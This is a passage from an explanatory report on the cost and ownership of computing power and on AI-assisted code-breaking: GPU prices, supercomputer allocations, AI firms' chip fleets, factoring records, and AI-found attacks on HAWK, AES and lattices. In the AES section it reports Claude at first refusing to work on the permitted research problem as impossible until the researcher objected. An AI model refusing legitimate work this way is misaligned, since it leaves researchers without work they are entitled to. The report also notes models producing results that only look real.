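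Accuracy was close to that of native arithmetic in ordinary tests but fell when a matrix contained both very large and very small numbers. NVIDIA's library therefore checks the numbers first and uses native arithmetic where necessary. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that these safeguards take under 10% of the running time.

Emulation speeds up complete programs less than it speeds up single matrix multiplications. In October 2025 NVIDIA reported that it made Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used program for simulating materials, 1.5 times as fast. A program speeds up this much if it spends half its time multiplying matrices and that half becomes three times as fast. The tools in *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration of Ab Initio Electronic Structure Calculations* (2026) intercept a CPU program's matrix multiplications and send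 them to the GPU's 8-bit units, without any change to the program. *GPU acceleration of the numerical-atomic-orbital DFT code OpenMX with GEMMul8* (2026) raises the possibility of running precise materials calculations on consumer cards that cost $1,000 to $2,000.

It is disputed how much scientific computing can rely on emulation. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 10% is suitable. Ten of the 11 programs and benchmarks they studied spend little of their time on large matrix multiplications. The researchers work for AMD, which is preparing a chip with fast native 64-bit arithmetic, so the conclusion suits their employer, but their measurements are detailed.

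Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN computing centre in Japan, argues that programmers can rewrite most other matrix-like calculations, including grid updates, as 8-bit matrix operations. The software would have to do the conversions inside the chip to avoid slow memory access. The exception is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in physics codes, which he expects to run five to seven times slower than the B300's memory would allow. His argument relies mostly on a performance model, and full measurements are still to come. The AMD team's measurements are a better guide for someone choosing a chip to rent today, because few scientific programs have the software Matsuoka describes.

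### Computing time without a bill

Many scientists with tightly coupled problems apply for time on public supercomputers instead of renting. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme distributes up to 60% of the available time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, applicants for 2027 can expect between 500,000 and two million node-hours per machine, over one to three years. A node is one server with several GPUs. Outside experts judge a proposal's scientific merit and "computational readiness", according to Teknovation.biz. Successful applicants who publish their results pay nothing for the time.

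Applicants for supercomputer time must write a convincing proposal, wait for the next application round and already have a program that runs well on a very large machine. A scientist with a good idea but untested software may find it easier to get $10,000 of cloud time.

The awards for 2026 include 470,000 node-hours on Frontier for a study of the thin gas between galaxies, led by Brant Robertson of the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to OLCF (2026). The equivalent cloud bill is:

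*cloud bill = node-hours × H100s that match one node × price per GPU-hour*

A Frontier node has four AMD MI250X accelerators. By the manufacturers' peak figures, it matches 3.8 H100s in memory speed and 5.6 H100s in 64-bit arithmetic speed. The table uses October 2026 prices, both from actual transactions and as advertised. It assumes that the program runs equally well on NVIDIA chips, that no GPU sits idle and that storage is free.

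| What the rented GPUs must match | GPU-hours | Bill at $2.74 per GPU-hour | Bill at $3.53 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 1.8 million | $4.9 million | $6.3 million |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.6 million | $7.2 million | $9.3 million |

The award is therefore worth roughly $5 million to $9 million and provides seven to ten times the GPU time needed to factor RSA-896. A nuclear physics project led by Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge has a larger award, with a million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora (INCITE, 2026).

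The same computing time costs much less on the public machine. Lange and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a node-hour on a hypothetical $600 million supercomputer with 10,000 nodes would cost $2.35, including power and storage. A comparable cloud server cost about $40 an hour. At the supercomputer rate, Robertson's allocation would cost about $1.1 million, between an eighth and a quarter of the cloud bill in the table. They assumed the machine would be busy 90% of the time, which is possible because scientists queue to use it.

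Even with enough money, the project might not be able to replace its allocation. If it uses 1,000 nodes at once, it needs them for about 20 days. A cloud customer would have to rent about 3,800 to 5,600 H100s on one fast network for that period. AI companies use clusters of this size, but they usually secure them through long contracts.

### Held back by price or by the machine?

Most fields include several kinds of computation, so the classification below is approximate.

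| Work | Communication | Usual precision | Main obstacle to renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detectors, as at IceCube | almost none | 32-bit | price |
| Proteins, as many short simulations | little | mostly 32-bit | price |
| Electronic structure of materials | moderate, often with large matrices | 64-bit, sometimes emulated | price, up to a few thousand GPUs |
| Weather, climate and fluid flow | constant, between neighbours | 32-bit or 64-bit | fast links, and often 64-bit speed |
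| Lattice physics | constant and heavy | a mixture | fast links |

Researchers whose computations are in the first two rows can turn almost any extra money into results, and can wait for cheap machines. Materials scientists are also in a good position if their programs spend most of their time computing with large matrices.

For fluid and lattice physics simulations, the type of machine matters most once a simulation needs more than one server. The eight GPUs inside a server are connected by very fast links, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Anyone who can pay about $28 an hour can run a fluid simulation that fits in that memory. For larger simulations, the network between servers starts to determine the running time.

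Scientists can sometimes use less precise arithmetic. Some weather software now uses 32-bit numbers for calculations that once used 64-bit numbers, which makes it faster on almost any GPU. Scientists who need native 64-bit arithmetic depend on which chips manufacturers choose to build. AMD's MI430X, due in 2027, keeps fast 64-bit circuits, but scientists will be able to rent one only if a cloud provider expects enough customers to justify buying it.

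## Who holds the machines, and what can AI companies do that their customers cannot?

In 2019 the largest computers built from AI chips belonged to governments, which used them for science. Companies now own most of the computing power in such systems. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected public information on 500 large systems that entered service between 2019 and early 2025. Over that period, companies' share of total computing power rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Joint projects account for the rest.

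The gap between company and public systems is still growing. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times, so the ratio between them doubles about every two years. In March 2025 the largest known system was Colossus, which had 200,000 chips. Its hardware had cost its owner, the AI company xAI, about $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each.

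Pilz and colleagues estimate that their sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, for example, and none of Apple's. Governments announce their machines more readily than companies do, so the public sector's true share is probably below 15%.

### Who owns the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI has since tried to count all the leading AI chips worldwide. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% less than two years earlier. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total.

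Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million of them and Meta 2.3 million.

The H100-equivalent is a reasonable unit for AI training but a poor one for other work. A B300 counts as about two and a half H100s, although its native 64-bit arithmetic is far slower than an H100's. Nearly 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs, which Google designed to multiply matrices for AI. Sieving is a very different job, and the GPU programs behind the 2026 records would have to be rewritten to run on a TPU. Google's other million or so H100-equivalents would probably be more useful for codebreaking.

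Estimates of each country's share of computing power depend on what researchers count. Pilz and colleagues counted machines by location and found about 75% of the computing power in their sample in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI, which counts chips by owner, attributes just over 5% to Chinese companies. Epoch's figure is nine months more recent and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers. One estimate puts smuggling in 2024 at over 100,000 A100s and H100s. Chinese companies' 5% is about a million H100-equivalents, so another 100,000 would raise their share by only half a percentage point.

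Nobody has a comparable recent figure for the public sector. Epoch AI puts most government and university machines in a large category of "other" owners that it can't fully break down.

### How anyone can know this

Chip owners don't have to register their chips, so Epoch AI estimates total sales from the manufacturers' revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. NVIDIA has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate each customer's share of that half, and Epoch AI compares these estimates with what each buyer reports spending on buildings and equipment.

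Figures for a company's chip purchases can differ widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, in 2024. Meta had said in January of that year it planned to buy 340,000.

Chips also take time to install after the manufacturer records the sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The total sold roughly tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, it will be close to 60 million by the end of the year.

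### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. They rent from cloud companies, mostly under multi-year contracts, so this report counts their fleets as internal lab capacity. Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their AI laboratories have to share them with advertising systems, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used for its own models at the end of 2025. The last column compares these fleets with the roughly 1,100 GPUs that were running on average while Weis factored RSA-896.

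| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range | RSA-896 job as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.06% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.09% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 0.11% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 0.18% |

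The five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if 16 million were in service, and about half if only 12 million were.

The OpenAI estimate starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts power use at about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and network, and about 2,090 watts for each GB200, a newer chip that counts as 2.53 H100s. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows NVIDIA's sales, which gives 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

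The Anthropic figure is less well supported because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025. Perhaps most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year, or perhaps it pays less for the same capacity because much of its fleet consists of chips designed by Amazon and Google.

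Control of these fleets can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, still owns the chips, but Anthropic now decides what they compute.

### What universities have

In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* and found that a typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time. Factoring RSA-896 on eight H100s would take almost four years. Khandelwal's team also showed that careful programming can stretch a small allocation. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. The team reproduced it on four GPUs in 18 days, using a little over a third of the GPU time.

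Academics can rent more if they have the money, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for them. Pilz and colleagues also cite a count in which the academic share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

Governments have responded with public programmes. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free time on government machines and on capacity that companies donate. Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200s, each with one GPU of the same generation as the H100. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

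EuroHPC, a joint programme of the European Union and participating countries, has a larger machine. Its JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200s. EuroHPC has also chosen sites across Europe for "AI factories", which offer start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help.

These machines are powerful enough to set factoring records. If the work could be divided perfectly among their GPUs, JUPITER could supply 30 GPU-years in 11 hours and Isambard-AI could do so in two days. But JUPITER amounts to about 1.4% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and hundreds of research groups compete for it. A cryptographer who wants a large share has to persuade reviewers that a factoring computation is worth more than the climate or materials research it would displace.

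### Why a company short of chips has idle ones

AI companies have idle GPUs even though they constantly complain about a shortage of computing power, mainly because large jobs need many connected GPUs at the same moment. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, current jobs occupy 900, and the next job in the queue needs 256. The 100 free GPUs, and any others that become free, stay idle until there are enough for the new job. Just before it starts, as many as 255 may be idle.

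Changes in user demand also leave some GPUs idle. A company that answers questions for millions of people needs enough GPUs for the busiest hour of the day, so it has some to spare at night. Companies also keep spare servers ready during large training jobs, because one failed GPU can stop thousands of others.

Some idle time occurs during jobs. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, some GPUs generate a model's attempts at a task and others update the model. If each group has to wait for the other, both sit idle part of the time. SemiAnalysis calls this too wasteful to be practical at scale, and developers now let the two groups work at the same time. Other users can do little with these pauses because they are short and the model still fills the GPUs' memory.

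Gaps between jobs are easier to use. The cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, can fill them with low-priority jobs and stop those jobs as soon as regular work needs the GPUs. Sieving tolerates such interruptions well. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), the RSA-896 computation ran this way, between Anthropic's regular jobs.

Even a small share of a very large GPU fleet's time is a lot of computing. If a company has a million GPUs and 1% of their time is idle and usable, it has 10,000 spare GPU-years every year, enough to factor more than 300 numbers the size of RSA-896. A university with 64 GPUs would need almost five years to factor one, even if 10% of their time were spare.

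### Spending a million dollars without a budget

Large companies usually control spending by requiring a manager to approve each purchase. A low-priority job on GPUs the company has already bought or leased involves no purchase, and the company's bill for them stays the same. The engineer still needs access to the cluster and permission to run the job, but the finance department may never see a request for the $920,000 that factoring RSA-896 would have cost at market rates.

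A renter also pays for mistakes. Wasting 10% of the GPU time for RSA-260 on failed runs would add about $41,000 to the bill. An engineer using idle machines loses only time, and can therefore test an uncertain idea at full scale.

Google used its fleet in a similar way before AI companies had large ones. In February 2017, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced the first collision for SHA-1, a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Marc Stevens of CWI had published the outline of an attack in 2013, and Google supplied the machines. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* that the work took about 6,500 CPU-years and 100 GPU-years.

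"The first collision for full SHA-1" (2017) estimated that renting GPUs from Amazon for the second, harder phase of the attack would have cost $560,000 at the standard price, or $110,000 for a patient attacker who waited for cheap interruptible machines. The CPU work would have added about $2.8 million at 5 cents per core-hour, if each CPU-year means one core. Few academic cryptographers could have raised that much for one demonstration.

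Google's advantage didn't last long. In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin carried out their more powerful attack on SHA-1 for $75,000 on rented gaming cards. Three years of improved methods and falling GPU prices had made the work affordable on an ordinary research grant.

The September 2026 factorisations needed far fewer people than the SHA-1 collision, which took a team of specialists from two institutions. Lu and Weis each relied on an AI model for much of the programming, and each worked for a company that had both the model and the GPUs. An AI company's ordinary customers can pay to use its model, but they can't run their own code on its GPUs when they are idle, or use any stronger models it hasn't released.

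### Are idle GPUs free?

Lu put the marginal cost of factoring RSA-260 at zero, but a working GPU uses more electricity than an idle one. In the 1990s, when volunteers first lent their home computers to scientific projects, many processors drew about the same power idle or busy, so using their idle time took little extra electricity. Modern chips draw much less power when idle. Removing the extra heat a working chip produces also takes electricity.

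The bill for the 30 GPU-years behind RSA-896 is easy to estimate:

*extra electricity = GPU-hours × extra kilowatts per GPU × allowance for cooling × price per kilowatt-hour*

Epoch AI puts the power of an H100 server at 1.275 kilowatts per GPU. If an idle server draws 30% of that, running a GPU adds about 0.89 kilowatts compared with leaving it idle. If cooling adds another 30% and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 262,800 GPU-hours costs about $24,000, less than 3% of the $920,000 market cost. That electricity, about 300 megawatt-hours, is roughly what 27 average American homes use in a year.

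The electricity bill would fall to about $9,000 in an efficient building that pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, with servers that draw half their full power when idle. It would be about $85,000 in an inefficient building that pays 15 cents, if the operator would otherwise have switched the machines off. The objection is correct, but even the higher bill is less than a tenth of the market price.

It is less clear who pays the extra $24,000. If an AI company leases its GPUs at a fixed price that includes power, the cloud provider pays it, and the AI company's marginal cost may be zero. If the lease charges for power separately, the AI company pays.

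The value of other work that could have filled the gaps matters far more. If Anthropic could have earned a net $1.50 for each GPU-hour, factoring RSA-896 cost it $394,000 in lost income. This figure is probably too high, because scattered gaps that may close at any moment are hard to sell. But AI companies have plenty of their own work that splits into small pieces, such as testing models or generating training data, and some of it could have used the same machines. Each part of the sieve fits on a single GPU, whereas a large model may need eight or more connected GPUs and several minutes to load. Some of the gaps were therefore probably useless for AI work, but probably not all of them.

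The matrix step also weakens the claim that such jobs run entirely on leftover GPU capacity. If it took the same share of GPU time for RSA-896 as for RSA-260, it needed about 1,000 GPU-days. Finishing in four days would take about 260 closely connected GPUs with few interruptions, and a group of GPUs like that is useful for AI.

According to Weis's account, as reported by technews, 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with a data centre's worth of GPUs. A fleet of a million GPUs with 1% of its time to spare would complete the 900 GPU-years of sieving in 33 days. The matrix step would still need roughly 400 linked GPUs for three months, which would cost about $3 million to rent. An engineer could do the sieving on idle GPUs but would have to ask for the linked ones.

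### The three kinds of capacity compared

The table uses the GPU prices given earlier, with 30 GPU-years as the example of a large job. The full cost of owning assumes $40,000 per GPU and machines that are busy 80% of the time.

| | Private capacity | Cloud capacity | Internal lab capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | $200,000 or more for a server with eight H100s | a few dollars for one GPU-hour | billions of dollars a year for a leading developer, nothing for its employee |
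| Speed of access | weeks to months to buy, then a wait in the queue | minutes for a few GPUs, possibly months for thousands in a shortage | as soon as GPUs fall idle, but regular jobs can interrupt |
| Scale | usually tens to thousands of GPUs, tens of thousands in national machines | up to a few thousand without a long contract | hundreds of thousands or more, with thousands idle at times |
| Cost of 30 GPU-years | $515,000 in full, about $24,000 on idle machines | $720,000–$930,000 | about $24,000 in electricity, plus the value of any work displaced |
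| Who can see the work | the owner's administrators, and reviewers if users apply for time | the provider sees the account, the bill and the number of machines | the company's own staff, and a landlord that sees how busy the machines are |

A university or an ordinary company that owns GPUs can use their idle time as cheaply as an AI developer can, but it has much less idle time to use. Renters can reach a large scale for a short time, but they pay the market price for every hour, including hours when their GPUs are waiting for data.

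An outsider with a million dollars can do nearly everything Weis did in sieving and other loosely coupled work, if a provider has the GPUs. The outsider will leave a contract, a payment and a customer account. An employee who uses a company's idle GPUs leaves entries in its internal logs. The public heard about both September records only because the people who set them chose to announce them.

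## Does AI turn the cost of chips into a cost of access to models?

The cost of factoring RSA-896, $920,000 at market rates or $24,000 in electricity, covers running a method that mathematicians had already worked out. Finding a better method is a separate expense, which until recently was mostly experts' time. Part of that expense can now be the bill for using an AI model.

*total cost = cost of finding the method + number of runs × cost per run*

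Somebody has to find a method only once, and if they publish it, everyone else pays only to run it. Looking for a better one makes financial sense when

*chance of success × saving per run × number of runs > cost of the search*

Cheap discovery of improvements matters most for the most expensive computations. Factoring one 1,024-bit RSA key would cost about $28 million, so a 10% improvement would save $2.8 million, and a $100,000 search for that improvement would break even at a 3.6% chance of success. For a number the size of RSA-260, the same improvement would save only $41,000, so the search would lose money on a single run even if it were certain to succeed.

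### Sixty hours on HAWK

The $100,000 figure comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which describes two attacks found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST.

HAWK depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a familiar lattice in disguise, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. Lattices can have symmetries; a square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the attacker's task easier. Mythos found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, which the earlier work hadn't established was possible.

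Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. The person in charge, a theoretical computer scientist by background but not an expert on lattices, mostly advised on things like how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours in total.

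The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength, measured in bits. For HAWK-256, a small version that its designers offered as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack runs in a few hours on this version. If it takes three hours on a server that rents for $2 an hour, a run costs $6. Assuming an operation takes equally long in both attacks, the old one would have taken the same server about 23,000 years and cost $400 million.

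Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But efficiency was the main reason to choose HAWK over its rivals, and the designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, as Ivezic reports.

### Seven rounds of AES

The second attack is on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds save time by storing intermediate results in a huge table and looking for matches. At one stage, the previous attack had to try 256 possible values of an unknown. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate,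 but with some further savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one.

This search also cost about $100,000. A researcher wrote software that let Claude propose ideas and test them experimentally, but at first Claude treated improving on the known attacks as impossible and wouldn't work on the problem. After the researcher pointed out that models give up on such problems too easily, Claude redesigned its own setup to look for new ideas. The researcher then suggested seven rounds as the target and sent only three substantive messages over the next three days, none of which contained any cryptography. One began, "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Claude found the key idea after three days and refined it over a few more. By then it had written a billion tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure model usage.

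Nobody can carry out this attack. The attacker must first persuade the owner of the key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Encrypting them at a billion messages a second would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe. The attack then needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. If a GPU can do ten billion of these per second, they would cost about $60 trillion at $3.50 per GPU-hour. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013, and doubts whether a working program would achieve the calculated speed-up.

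The table compares these two attacks with a later one by the same model on LEA, a cipher for small devices.

| Target | Best earlier attack | New attack | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | yes, in a few hours |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | about 2⁹⁷–2⁹⁹ operations (derived), 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 2⁸⁹ operations, 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | no |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ operations, 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | fewer than 2³⁰ messages | yes, in under an hour on a desktop computer |

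We can therefore infer almost nothing about the cost of running an attack from the cost of finding it. Two searches that cost the same found one attack that costs a few dollars to run and another that no government could afford to run.

### What the $100,000 leaves out

At $3.50 per GPU-hour, $100,000 would rent about 28,600 GPU-hours, or 3.3 GPU-years. That is a quarter of the GPU time for RSA-260, and enough to run about 480 GPUs for the 60 hours of the HAWK search. The search probably used fewer, because the price of model usage also covers the company's research and profit. So a customer who pays for a search like this still pays for chips, but indirectly and at a price set by the model's developer.

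The figure doesn't include the cost of paying people to check the answer. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack took two researchers nearly a month to verify, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to do so. At an illustrative $150 an hour, 400 hours would add $60,000. Green, who has been testing models on his own research questions, warns that they are even better at producing results that only look real. A university department with an expert in the right field can identify these, but a newcomer with $100,000 may be unable to unless the attack can be run from start to finish.

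Green describes the HAWK attack as a more thorough application of well-known tools, so the model didn't invent a new branch of mathematics. Two years of human review had missed the attack, which suggests that too few experts had time to try everything. Using a model is a good substitute for that kind of labour.

### Agents that write the factoring code

In the 2026 factoring work, AI agents mainly replaced programming skill. The number field sieve and the open-source program CADO-NFS had been public for years, but moving the program to GPUs required someone who understood both the sieve and how GPUs use memory. Lu had help from the agent Devin, and Weis from Claude. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the records to "faster engineering, not a math break".

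Factoring code suits agents because its output is easy to check. An agent can write a new version of the sieving routine, run it on a small number and compare the relations with those from the original program. It can also check a relation by multiplying its primes, which gives back the value they came from if the relation is correct. Once the output is right, the agent can time the routine, change it and time it again. A human expert would do the same, but an agent can try many more versions in a day.

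Lu and Weis's success suggests that a competent engineer no longer needs a team of specialists. It doesn't show that a complete beginner could have done it, because Lu and Weis still had to decide what to build and keep a large number of GPUs working for ten days or more. As programming gets easier, a lack of GPUs becomes a larger part of what stops people from setting records.

### Lattices in November

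On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several standards that NIST has chosen to replace RSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models. Anthropic had shared them two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts.

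The most important result is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as roughly

*work = n^(constant × log n)*

where n measures the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial, and it grows far more slowly than exponential time. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by about 130,000. With an exponential running time of 2ⁿ, the same change would multiply it by a number with 78 digits.

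The two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, become stronger by adding components while keeping n at 256, but the new algorithm gains most when n grows. CIRG found that attacking them with this algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. No amount of money could buy that much computation, and the quantum computer needed to run the attack doesn't exist.

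CIRG expects the attack to improve, but recommends that organisations keep adopting the new standards, because much smaller quantum computers could break the systems those standards replace. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure, and Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system. CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Outsiders could then estimate the cost of an unsuccessful search, which they can't work out from the cost of a successful one.

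### The findings that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

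Neither the governments nor the companies have said which algorithms are affected, how much computing it took to find the weaknesses, or how much an attacker would need to exploit them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, came closest when he called the discovery new and valid, and said he expected it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). An attack that needs enormous computing power would fit that description, but so would one that needs little and that few people know about. Whitehouse wouldn't say whether the threat involves quantum computers, so the type of machine is also unknown.

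The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to remove several encryption methods it doesn't approve for those networks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that this guidance doesn't describe the methods as broken or weakened. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the inferences outside experts have drawn from it, but no official statement confirms them. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking encryption in practical use as a result of the findings.

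### Nine hundred and fifty agents and a dispute over credit

In a similar case from biology, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to work that many hours, though an agent's hour and a person's hour aren't equivalent. The work suits many agents because each can examine different sequences.

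CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown and that researchers disputed the credit (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had said in September that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

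The dispute affects how much of the result came from the 20,000 agent-hours. If biologists steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, a customer without that knowledge might spend the same amount and find nothing. The HAWK search is better evidence that model usage can replace expertise, because Anthropic described the human guidance in some detail and anyone can test the attack.

### Who can buy this kind of research?

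Many universities, companies and criminal groups could afford a $100,000 bill. It is about a quarter of the market cost of factoring RSA-260, and the buyer doesn't have to find hundreds of available GPUs. Models from several developers can also do some of this work. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks. Each of the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks, and between six and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. One of the five, GLM-5.2, is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own or rented machines.

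The benchmark is weaker evidence for new discoveries than for known ones, because a model's training data may have included the published attacks. Some results were new, however, including an attack that exploits a design flaw in the encryption scheme SpoC.

The strongest results have all come from models that the public couldn't use at the time. Mythos Preview was still unreleased when Anthropic published the HAWK attack, and Green said he didn't have "Mythos and $100k to spend". He had tried at least one other unreleased model, so some outsiders do get access, but by invitation. The lattice results and the undisclosed findings also came from unreleased models. Even the benchmark tested a later version of Mythos than the one used to attack HAWK, according to The Hacker News (2026).

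Customers may not be able to use a released model's code-breaking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring. The Information reported this on 30 November, in an article quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post whose title is a guess about the undisclosed findings. Even an employee with access to the model and the GPUs may therefore not be allowed to use them on such problems.

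The evidence so far supports the optimistic reading for thorough searches of well-understood techniques, especially when a computer can check the answer. For the most advanced results, access to the model matters more than the $100,000. How long those with access keep their advantage depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge in their joint statement that American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. If an open-weight model becomes as capable as Mythos Preview was in July, customers will no longer need a developer's consent. They will again pay only for GPU time, which for a search like the one for HAWK will be at most about 480 H100s for 60 hours if the open model is as efficient.

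## What can providers and governments see of how compute is used?

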